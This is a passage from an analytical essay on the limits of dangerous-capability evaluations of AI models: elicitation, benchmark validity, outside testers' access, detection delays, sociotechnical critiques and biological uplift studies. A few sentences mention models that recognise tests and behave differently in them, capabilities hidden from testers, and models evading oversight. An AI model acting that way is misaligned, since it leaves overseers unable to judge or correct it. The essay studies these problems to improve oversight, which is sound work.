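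The reasoning about upper bounds is sound, but a model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it isn't dangerous. If skilled testers spend weeks on a model and it still can't finish even simple steps, it is less likely to be dangerous than a model nobody has examined. How much less likely depends on the quality of the testers' work and the difficulty of the test.

### What a passed test can prove

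Righetti objects that good test results may not show that a model is dangerous. He imagines the head of an AI company who wants to know whether a new model could teach an untrained person to make a biological weapon. The model scores in the top 1% at the Biology Olympiad, but skeptics reply that it is repeating what anyone could look up. The company then commissions questions that a search engine can't answer, and the model does well again. Skeptics now say that laboratory work takes more than facts, so the company has the model diagnose failed experiments. Even if it passes this test, an amateur might not know what to ask it, or might contaminate a sample by touching the bottle with the pipette.

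Righetti called this "a weird one-directionality", because a model that fails the tests is probably safe, but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. Companies respond to each success by making the tests a little harder. He worried that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026, and that many decision-makers would still think the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards.

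Righetti's view is compatible with that of Barnett and Thiergart, who trusted successes more than failures, because they were asking different questions. Barnett and Thiergart wanted to know whether a model can do the task in the test, and a success shows that it can. Righetti was asking about the harmful task, which is much harder. His claim that failure suggests safety also depends on the testers having elicited the model's abilities well.

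A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the two concerns are related. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to three tests.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
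| Easy, with good elicitation | 95% | 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Easy, with poor elicitation | 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 77% | 4.3% |

Passing the easy test raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 15%, because so many harmless models pass too. Failing it is reassuring if the test was run well, but much less so otherwise. Passing the hard test is alarming, but failing it is less reassuring than failing a well-run easy test, because 40% of dangerous models in this example would also fail. A company therefore needs both kinds of test.

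Righetti wanted evaluators to start from the most convincing test they could imagine and work backwards. His "gold standard" is a trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half have an AI mentor and half have only the internet. Each gets $50,000, perhaps three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab. They have to find and adapt the procedure, buy the equipment, get past the sellers' identity checks and learn the practical skills on their own. To reduce the danger, the organizers could choose a defective virus that would cause mild symptoms at worst, and have a trusted team carry out the riskiest steps.

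Righetti acknowledged that even with this trial, people might disagree about who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action or only a 50% one. He noted that OpenAI had run into the same difficulty in an earlier biology study. OpenAI treated an expert rating of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, but conceded that the number was fairly arbitrary.

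Readers of the post also argued that if both groups did well, the result would be frightening, but safeguards on AI models would do little to help. Lack of laboratory experience seemed to them a weak barrier, since many people learn to use a pipette as students and could teach others. They added that a trial with complete beginners would not show how much a model helps someone with a year of training, who may be the more likely attacker.

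### What the score stands for

Even with good elicitation, a test might measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as how well a score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers measure traits, such as personality, that they can't observe directly.

In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) proposed that AI researchers adopt a four-level framework from the social sciences. Applied to biological weapons, it might look like this:

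- **Background concept:** the broad idea that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
- **Systematized concept:** a precise version of that idea, such as Karnofsky's amateur with a set budget, a deadline and a substantial chance of success.
- **Instrument:** the test itself, for example a set of questions about why a virology experiment failed.
- **Measurement:** the result, say 70% correct.

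In the 2024 version of their paper, Wallach and colleagues observed that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. Writing out the second level makes the gap between them easier to see. Nobody has a formula for converting a score of 70% on a question set into the probability that Karnofsky's amateur releases a working weapon.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences for gaps between what the benchmarks measured and what they claimed to measure. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

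Safety benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. About 79% relied on pass or fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity. They described the usual design as a proxy of a proxy, in which researchers first reduce safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the answers to a number. In their example, halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm to users.

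In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for these problems by running 53 models on 56 public benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. The rankings from capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning and knowledge, were similar, but often as similar across subjects as within them, so these benchmarks may largely reflect one general ability. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently.

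A shared format, such as multiple choice or answers graded by another AI model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues cautioned that weak agreement doesn't prove a benchmark is badly built, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

None of these percentages can be applied directly to dangerous-capability tests. Bean and colleagues left out tests that companies released without peer review. Desai and colleagues left out every task that takes more than one exchange, including agent tasks and uplift studies. Many of the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review measure propensity rather than capability. Dangerous-capability evaluators also start from a threat model, so they are less likely to skip the second level of the framework. Bean and colleagues cited work by Phuong and colleagues as a good example of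 using a clear definition to guide task design. They also praised its repeated trials, which showed that models could do some tasks but were unlikely to succeed on any one attempt.

Several of these problems do apply to dangerous-capability tests. A multiple-choice test on laboratory methods may partly measure skill at multiple choice. Google DeepMind tested hacking with capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from a hobby and are not a representative sample of attacks on real networks. Bean and colleagues call this convenience sampling and recommend against it. If hacking and biology tests also turned out to reflect one general ability, a rising score would still be a reason for concern, since a more capable model can do more harm. But a company could not tell from the score which safeguard it needed.

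Benchmarks also become less useful over time. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. Saturation makes it hard to tell which model is best, and when scores on a dangerous-capability test bunch near the top, the test can no longer help show that a model is safe.

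Developers usually want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they have an incentive to score low on dangerous-capability tests, because a low score lets them release a model with fewer safeguards. Bova and colleagues warned that if developers train models not to show the behavior testers look for, the models may keep similar capabilities in a form that is harder to detect.

A score of 60% is easier to interpret when evaluators know how experts do on the same questions. About a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included such a human baseline. The comparison has to be fair, however. In a 2024 test of biology troubleshooting cited by Righetti, the models did much worse than PhD-level researchers, but the researchers could use tools and the models could not. Even a fair baseline only shows how a model compares with people on the test, so an expert-level score can still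 misrepresent the danger if the test differs from the threat.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability tests show what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. Risk also depends on how likely people are to attempt the harm, what stands in their way and how bad the result would be. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to combine test results with information about these factors. They also noted that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, in which case the results are again only a lower bound on what the model can do.

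One remedy Yu and colleagues proposed is to treat a model's failure rate on a safety benchmark as a lower bound on the risk in real use and add a margin. This is the same idea as METR's margin for capabilities. Yu and colleagues borrowed it from engineers, who multiply the expected load on a structure by a safety factor because their estimates are imperfect. But engineers can base their safety factors on long experience of structures that failed, and AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

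### Who assigns the level of danger

After the tests, a company has to decide what the scores mean for its safeguards. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, analyzed this step by treating the first version of Anthropic's RSP as an instrument for measuring catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so Anthropic estimated it from capability tests, red-teaming and the way it stored and released the model, and then assigned the model an AI Safety Level (ASL). Level 1 covered narrow systems such as chess programs, and level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the time. Level 3 required a substantially higher risk of misuse or some low-level ability to act autonomously. Anthropic had not yet worked out the details of level 4 and above.

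Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic's safety levels had no upper limit. Anthropic had modeled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which stop at 4. She feared that the company would keep changing what the undefined higher levels meant and put off hard decisions about safety. A scale with no upper limit might also suggest that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities, which nobody has shown.

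Leaving the higher levels undefined is defensible, because nobody can write good tests for systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger had argued that a company should admit such gaps in its policy and stop scaling until researchers fill them. This answers Kasirzadeh only if the company defines each level before it builds a model that might belong there. Otherwise it can set the threshold after it knows whether its own model would cross it.

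She also questioned the policy's thresholds for a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which the policy did not rigorously justify. A developer that wanted a lower classification for its model could argue for a higher figure. She also objected that the definition covered only harm that a single model causes directly, and so left out harm from many systems acting together.

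Kasirzadeh's accountability argument concerns false negatives, when a developer assigns a model too low a level. The developer chooses the threat models, runs the tests and interprets the results, and can then release the model with inadequate safeguards. She suggested tying financial obligations to the accuracy of the classification and setting up oversight panels with varied expertise to refine the criteria. Until better tests exist, she wanted companies to use larger safety buffers, placing a model at a higher level even when its estimated risk falls below the usual cutoff. Larger buffers would reduce false negatives, but they would not address the developer's conflict of interest unless someone else could check the classification.

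### What outside testers get to see

Outside testers could provide that check, but they often have little access or time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send it prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune it or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine and alter its internal workings.

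Many outside testers get only black-box access. They can find dangerous capabilities this way, but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which techniques they choose. Fine-tuning would give them a better, though still uncertain, estimate of the model's maximum ability, which Barnett and Thiergart said nobody could establish.

Evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AISI had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues wrote that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolding for the particular model or repeat runs that went wrong. A team that finds nothing in a week has therefore learned much less than one that finds nothing in a month.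 Righetti's trial took three months, which is longer than either a week or 20 business days.

Outside testers also need to know how the company ran its own tests. Otherwise, they can't tell whether their results agree with the company's or whether both have missed the same thing. In one case, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance was useful, but much less so than reading the results would have been. Models can also recognize some tests and may behave differently in them, and Charnock and colleagues thought full transcripts of the company's tests could help outsiders notice this.

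Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving testers deep access. Testers could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around the safeguards, and supporting them takes staff time. A long testing period can delay a release, or the model may change so much during testing that the public gets a different model from the one tested. Charnock and colleagues thought companies could manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of what each tester opened and a dedicated contact person. They also argued that better access would reduce false alarms, since testers could recheck a worrying result before reporting it.

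More access would not by itself make audits independent. Ziosi and colleagues described audits that companies called external even though the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

### When testing falls behind the models

AI models keep improving while evaluators build tests, so tests that work well today may not work well next year. Bova and colleagues' theoretical model of detection rates, from October 2024, shows the harm this delay could do. Its main example rates danger from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and the newest AI model's true danger level rises by one unit per time step.

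If the test sensitivity, or detection rate, is a constant r, the measured level settles at an average of about 1/r below the true level. The gap is half a unit at a sensitivity of 2 and two units at a sensitivity of 0.5. In the second case, the testers see a steadily rising score with no sign that it is too low. If evaluators stop building tests for higher levels, the gap keeps growing.

The next table shows how the tests perform as the true level rises from 5 to 10. The average delay includes only cases in which the tests detect the crossing.

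| Testing effort | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level (sensitivity 2) | Under 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level (sensitivity 0.5) | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then almost none (0.1) | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none (0.1) | 41% | 1.3 |

The 8% in the second row is exp(−0.5 × 5), because the tests can catch the model anywhere in the five units above the threshold. The last row has one unit of weak testing and four of almost none, which gives exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41%. Weak tests that cover every level are about as likely to eventually catch a dangerous model as strong tests that nearly stop one unit above the threshold, but they take longer. If testing drops off below the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%.

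Bova and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. For a while the estimates are accurate and the gap shrinks. Then the AI models become too capable for the early tests, and the gap widens quickly just when people have learned to trust the results. Starting late also causes problems, because evaluators then need to spend more in less time and know less about which levels to aim at.

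These numbers are illustrative. Real dangers don't lie on a single scale, and Bova and colleagues wrote that their assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice. They also could not work out the sensitivity of published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. The calculation overstates the tests' usefulness in one respect, because it doesn't include the possibility that a developer sees a warning and explains it away. Bova and colleagues listed this separately as a barrier to good testing and thought it especially likely near a release deadline.

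Evaluators have often made weaker claims for their tests than the ones these critics attack. Painter said that one proper use of dangerous-capability evaluations is to set the thresholds that trigger stronger security. A test can do this without measuring the exact amount of danger, as long as it gives a warning early enough. Barnett and Thiergart accepted that tests have a place in such a system, but thought the results could at best show the latest point at which a developer must act.

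Bova and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how early a threshold would have to be. For a 90% chance of detecting a model before it reaches a given level of danger, the developer has to set the threshold 2.3/r units below that level, where r is the sensitivity of the tests. This margin is about 1.2 units with a sensitivity of 2 and 4.6 units, almost half the scale, with a sensitivity of 0.5. Weak tests can therefore still provide an early warning if the developer is willing to add safeguards long before the danger arrives. But a developer that doesn't know the sensitivity of its tests can't work out how large the margin should be.

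## The objection that the tests narrow the picture of harm

Another group of critics objects to how governments and companies use the test results, and would object even if testers could measure a model's skill at hacking or weapons design perfectly. They argue that testing a model by itself for a few catastrophic abilities leaves out harms that arise in use, fall mainly on particular groups, or build up slowly. They also fear that once governments adopt the tests, "safety" will come to mean whatever the tests cover.

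### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

The most detailed version of this argument came from inside an AI company. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, all worked at Google DeepMind. They proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers, each of which takes in more of the setting in which people use the system:

- **Capability:** what the system and its technical parts do in isolation.
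- **Human interaction:** what happens to the people who use the system or see its output, and whether it works equally well for different groups.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens to society, the economy and the environment once many people use it.

A capability test for misinformation can measure how often a model states falsehoods. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and whether the application labels the text as AI-generated. The harm to public knowledge depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checkers and other trusted institutions. Weidinger and colleagues used "capability" more broadly than Shevlane and colleagues had, so their capability layer also includes tests for stereotypes or factual errors.

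Weidinger and colleagues drew on safety engineering to argue that AI evaluation should examine how components interact, as well as testing each one separately. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to check each component for ways it could fail and treat the combined checks as a safety assessment of the whole plant. That worked for fixed processes, but it works badly where people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause an accident even when every component works as intended.

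Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, collected every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. They reported that 85.6% of them belonged to the capability layer, 9.1% to human interaction and 5.3% to systemic impact. The figures are three years old, and they count published methods, so they don't show how often anyone used each one.

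According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), most safety evaluations also check single answers to prompts that researchers wrote, and those that use longer conversations mostly involve testers playing malicious users. These evaluations can catch an abusive or biased answer, but they are likely to miss the harm a lonely person may suffer from a relationship with a chatbot over months of daily conversation, when each reply looks harmless. The paper calls for studies of such sustained use, and a few researchers have started to use real chat logs or simulated users.

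### A hiring tool, layer by layer

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, and the model ranks applicants from one ethnic group below equally qualified applicants from another. The table shows what different kinds of test could reveal.

| Test | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Whether the model can hack, deceive or help build weapons | Everything about the ranking |
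| Benchmark on gender and occupation | Whether the model associates certain jobs with men or women | Bias by ethnicity, age or disability, and bias in ranking real applications |
| Identical applications under different names | Whether the name changes the ranking | Whether recruiters follow the ranking |
| Observation of recruiters at work | Whether they correct the model or defer to it | What happens when many employers use the same model |

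A model could score zero on tests for all nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed and still discriminate against job applicants. Nobody designed those tests to examine hiring, so this is not a fault in them, but a good result is no evidence that the model treats applicants fairly.

The second row describes a common way of testing for bias. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the earlier count to more than 200 evaluations published by December 2023. Of the 95 that dealt with toxic output or the misrepresentation of groups, 23% measured bias through associations between gender and occupation. Two of the best-known tests of this kind, Winogender and Winobias, began as checks on whether software could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused them as general measures of bias in much larger systems,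 and researchers copied the approach for image generators. Rauh and colleagues objected that this narrow test had become the standard for a broad problem, although it does not measure discrimination by age, disability, religion, nationality or class.

The third row also tests the model in isolation, and it would expose the bias in this example. So testers could address part of the objection by changing which abilities and tendencies they examine, while still working in the laboratory.

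The rest can't be fixed that way. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from this group. If the employers use different methods and their mistakes are unrelated, a qualified applicant has about a 0.2% chance of being wrongly rejected by all five. If they all use the same model and it wrongly rejects the same people every time, the chance is 30%. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so no test of the model alone could distinguish between them.

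### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, went further and argued that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. In their main example, a phishing email may only tell the recipient about an urgent deadline and ask them to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could not make the model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse ordinary emails too.

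They made the same argument about disinformation. Research had found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model to summarize real news stories, and then add the misleading context without the model's help.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defenses against misuse belong mainly where attacks arrive. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of blocked links. They allowed exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. In a correction, they withdrew another exception, for intimate images made without the subject's consent, because a model can't detect whether the subject consented.

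They still wanted people to test models for dangerous abilities. In their view, red-teaming can't settle whether a model could be misused, because any model could be, but it can give early warning of what attackers can newly do. If AI could automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering information on social media to hiding the traces, defenders would need to know. They thought outside groups should lead this work, because a developer that finds a danger it can't remove must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it despite the danger.

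This is close to Painter's view that tests should trigger stronger protections. The disagreement is about what to do after the warning. Under an if-then commitment, the developer restricts or secures its model, while Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into protecting email systems, software and other possible targets. A response, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that people have to decide case by case. That seems right. Society has had decades to build good spam filters, but where outside defenses are weak or slow to build, restricting the model may be the only protection available in time.

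Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to other failures. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If a model tends to evade oversight without anyone asking it to, part of the danger lies in the model, although the harm it can do still depends on what its operators let it access.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reached a similar conclusion from safety engineering. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. Safety engineers consider a system safe when its risk of harming people or its surroundings in a particular use is no higher than society has accepted. Aviation regulators, for example, check each design against the requirements for its type of aircraft. Khlaaf and West accused AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that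 the companies kept the engineers' vocabulary but replaced their methods with broad tests of capability. They were especially worried about military use, because a model's score on puzzles is a poor guide to how it will perform when it helps to select targets.

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can mislead. It is reassuring because it suggests that the model is too weak to do much damage, but in a targeting system or a hospital, the model's failures are themselves the danger. A model that can't write working malware may still mistake a civilian building for a military one, and evaluators would count its failure on the malware tests as evidence of safety.

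Khlaaf and West also asked who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They relied on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies' safety frameworks make promises such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without a comparable number or a public decision about how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West did accept that capability tests can be useful when evaluators combine them with systematic thinking about safety.

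### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh, who had criticized Anthropic's safety levels, has given a reason why these arguments should matter to people who worry about catastrophe as well as to those who care more about present harms. She distinguishes between two routes to an existential catastrophe. The decisive route is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative route, AI contributes to many smaller harms, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption, which reinforce one another and gradually weaken society. Eventually, a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse from which people can't recover.

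Thresholds for individual models would be of little use on the accumulative route. Every model could stay below every threshold while the total damage grew, and no single developer would cause enough of it to have a reason to stop. Google DeepMind had conceded part of this when it presented the work of Shevlane and colleagues, acknowledging that evaluations could miss some risks that depend too heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model.

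Kasirzadeh's argument has the same weakness as the older case for catastrophic risk, since it is about a collapse that hasn't happened. Nobody knows how much erosion a society can survive, and harmful trends often slow down or reverse when people respond to them. The advocates of dangerous-capability tests at least found something they could measure in today's models. For the accumulative route, researchers would have to track things like public trust and employment over many years and then work out how much of any change AI caused. The hypothesis is a good reason to start collecting such data, but it gives little idea of how likely such a collapse is.

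### Who decides what the tests cover

The tests' omissions matter more when governments rely on the tests. When the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) was published, governments and companies were already describing evaluations as a necessary part of governing the most general AI models. EU law required developers to evaluate these models for "systemic risks". Britain and the United States had obtained voluntary commitments from companies to let government institutes test their models, and France, Canada, Japan and Singapore had founded institutes with similar mandates.

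In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 publications that criticize benchmarks. They noted that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so the choice of test can affect a company's legal duties. They also found that commercial and competitive pressures often lead developers to pursue record scores at the expense of wider social concerns.

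The newest statement of the objection is also the most concerned with power. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, applied the work of Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who argued that ordinary social processes can oppress people even when nobody intends it. They found four of Young's five forms of oppression in the way the AI field uses benchmarks:

- **Exploitation:** researchers everywhere work to improve scores on popular tests, while a few rich companies collect most of the money and influence that result.
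- **Marginalization:** people without huge computing budgets, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- **Powerlessness:** users and many researchers have to accept scores that they can't check or challenge.
- **Cultural imperialism:** tests that mostly come from elite Western institutions pass for neutral standards.

Branford and Kraft described a closed cycle in which the people who build AI systems also decide how to evaluate them and profit when others adopt them. One of their examples was FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test that OpenAI funded and then used to advertise its o3 model. The public learned of the funding only after OpenAI had announced the model. Branford and Kraft called the injustice "avoidable" because the most powerful companies could change the system and have not, though they did not accuse most researchers of bad intentions. They wanted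 regulators to give the people affected by an AI tool a place to challenge its evaluation, and to require repeated tests for each particular use.

They were writing about benchmarks in general, and their argument only partly fits dangerous-capability tests. Companies don't compete for the highest score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, so the charge of exploitation is hard to apply, but the charge of powerlessness fits very well. Charnock and colleagues found that even professional outside testers often can't see enough to check a developer's results. Members of the public have no way to check them.

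### Evidence that other harms lost attention

Some critics make a stronger claim, that work on catastrophic risks has taken attention away from other harms. The best-known evidence comes from the British government's testing institute. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised that the institute would study all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In 2024 the institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts.

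On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". According to a Politico report quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, the institute also edited its website, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" among its reasons for evaluating models and deleting references to "unequal outcomes". In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, critics of the change included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute.

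Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little work on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, supported this reading when he said that its focus had been on security from the start. In that case, the government mainly withdrew a promise to study bias and ended little research.

It is also unclear whether catastrophic risks replaced bias. Transformer's writer saw the change as a return to them, and the government did mention chemical and biological weapons. But the government also announced a new team to study criminal misuse, citing fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms.

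The AI Now Institute had a different complaint. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf welcomed signs that the UK institute might examine the dangers of military AI, but feared that these systems would be approved after only superficial testing, before they were ready. She did not object to the removal of bias from the institute's remit, but wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. On the day it announced the institute's new name, the government had also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

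Spending figures are suggestive at best. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. Kyle named two programs to Parliament where work on bias would continue. One of them, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, gave out just over £465,000, according to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) by DSIT, the department Kyle headed in February 2025. The institute's funding is about 140 times that amount, but it is an annual budget for a whole institute, while the grants were a single round and only part of what the government spends on bias. Neither figure shows that money moved from one subject to the other.

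Published research suggests the opposite, at least up to 2023. Nearly half of the evaluations that Rauh and colleagues collected dealt with toxicity or the representation of groups, and they listed malicious use, which includes weapons, among the areas with too few tests. Their count ended just as the government institutes were starting up, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards. The evidence for displacement is weak. It shows that one government narrowed the official purpose of one institute, but not that work on other harms shrank as a result.

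### How well the replies work

One reply is that the worst harms deserve their own tests because nobody can undo them. An employer that discovers a biased hiring tool can stop using it and compensate the applicants, however inadequately, but a pandemic can't be reversed, so society can't safely learn about that danger by trial and error. This is a strong argument for running dangerous-capability evaluations, which few of the critics want to abolish, but it doesn't justify calling a model "safe" because it passed. Developers could answer much of the objection by reporting exactly which abilities they tested for, without describing the model as safe.

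Another reply is that other institutions deal with the other harms. Kyle (2025) made this argument in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, saying that his department was addressing bias through the fairness challenge and its work on AI assurance. Dividing the work makes sense, since an expert on viruses is rarely the best person to audit a recruitment process. Discrimination law also applies to employers whatever software they use. A regulator that examines an employer's actual decisions is looking at the model in context, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

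But this reply works only if another institution has been given the task of addressing these harms and has the money and other means to do it. In its findings on the fairness challenge, DSIT noted that detecting bias requires demographic data and that organizations face practical difficulties with it. Responsibility for the effect of many employers using one model is even harder to assign, because each employer can answer only for its own decisions.

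Finally, some of the same institutes look beyond the isolated model. Since the change of name, the UK institute has continued to study how AI persuades people and how users come to rely on chatbots emotionally. These studies observe people as well as models, so they belong to Weidinger and colleagues' second layer. They answer the objection directly for these two harms, but they would not help the rejected job applicant. They also do not answer Branford and Kraft's complaint about power, because the institute still chooses which harms to study.

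## Biological weapons: whether higher scores mean higher risk

Evaluators have studied biological weapons more closely than almost any other danger. By 2025, leading models were outscoring virologists on written tests, and researchers had begun to check whether people with a model could do more in practice than people without one. These comparisons are the best available evidence on whether a high score reflects real danger.

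### From the ideal experiment to the quick test

In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky started with an experiment that would answer the question directly and worked down to tests that are practical for companies to run on every model.

| Test | What happens | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized experiment | Determined people without expertise try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without | Nothing, but nobody could run it safely or quickly |
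| Laboratory proxy | Participants attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real one | Certainty that the harmless version is as difficult; it is also still slow and expensive |
| Expert role-play | A human expert advises participants by chat, playing the part of a future model | Direct evidence about any existing model |
| Question set | The model, or a person using it, answers questions about biology or chemistry | All the practical work, and the problems that come up during it |

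The role-play tests the threat model even though no AI takes part. If novices with a real expert on call did little better than novices without one, an AI adviser would probably not help them much either. Testers can also see from the conversations where novices get stuck, and turn those moments into questions for a model.

As Righetti argued, a good score on a question set is ambiguous. Karnofsky pointed out that the model may have memorized similar questions during training. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies as the strongest evidence of AI-enabled biological risk, and simpler evaluations as weaker but still important.

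### Planning an attack on paper

The first controlled studies appeared in January 2024 and tested only planning. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the American research organization RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack as an exercise. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

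Judges rated the plans on a nine-point scale. Groups with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only groups, and groups with the other scored 0.56 points lower. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced gaps at least this large 87% and 25% of the time, respectively.

Fifteen groups are too few to reveal a modest effect, and Mouton and colleagues noted that the results were sensitive to who was in each group. They also suggested that such attacks are so hard to plan that every group's plan was bound to have serious flaws. If so, the study could have missed a model that helped somewhat but not enough to produce a workable plan.

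OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger study, which Phuong described in her talk. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each cohort had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone, in a session of up to five hours, on research tasks covering five stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from GPT-4 users.

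GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness, a measure of how much necessary detail the answers included, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants, it could detect only very large effects. The experts also used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain may not be due to their expertise. Some of the gain in completeness may exist only because language models write long answers.

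OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both studies were too limited to be conclusive and would be more useful as guides for designing better ones. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm, and for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Skeptics and worried experts could agree on these needs, but companies continued to rely mainly on cheaper tests.

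### Outscoring the virologists

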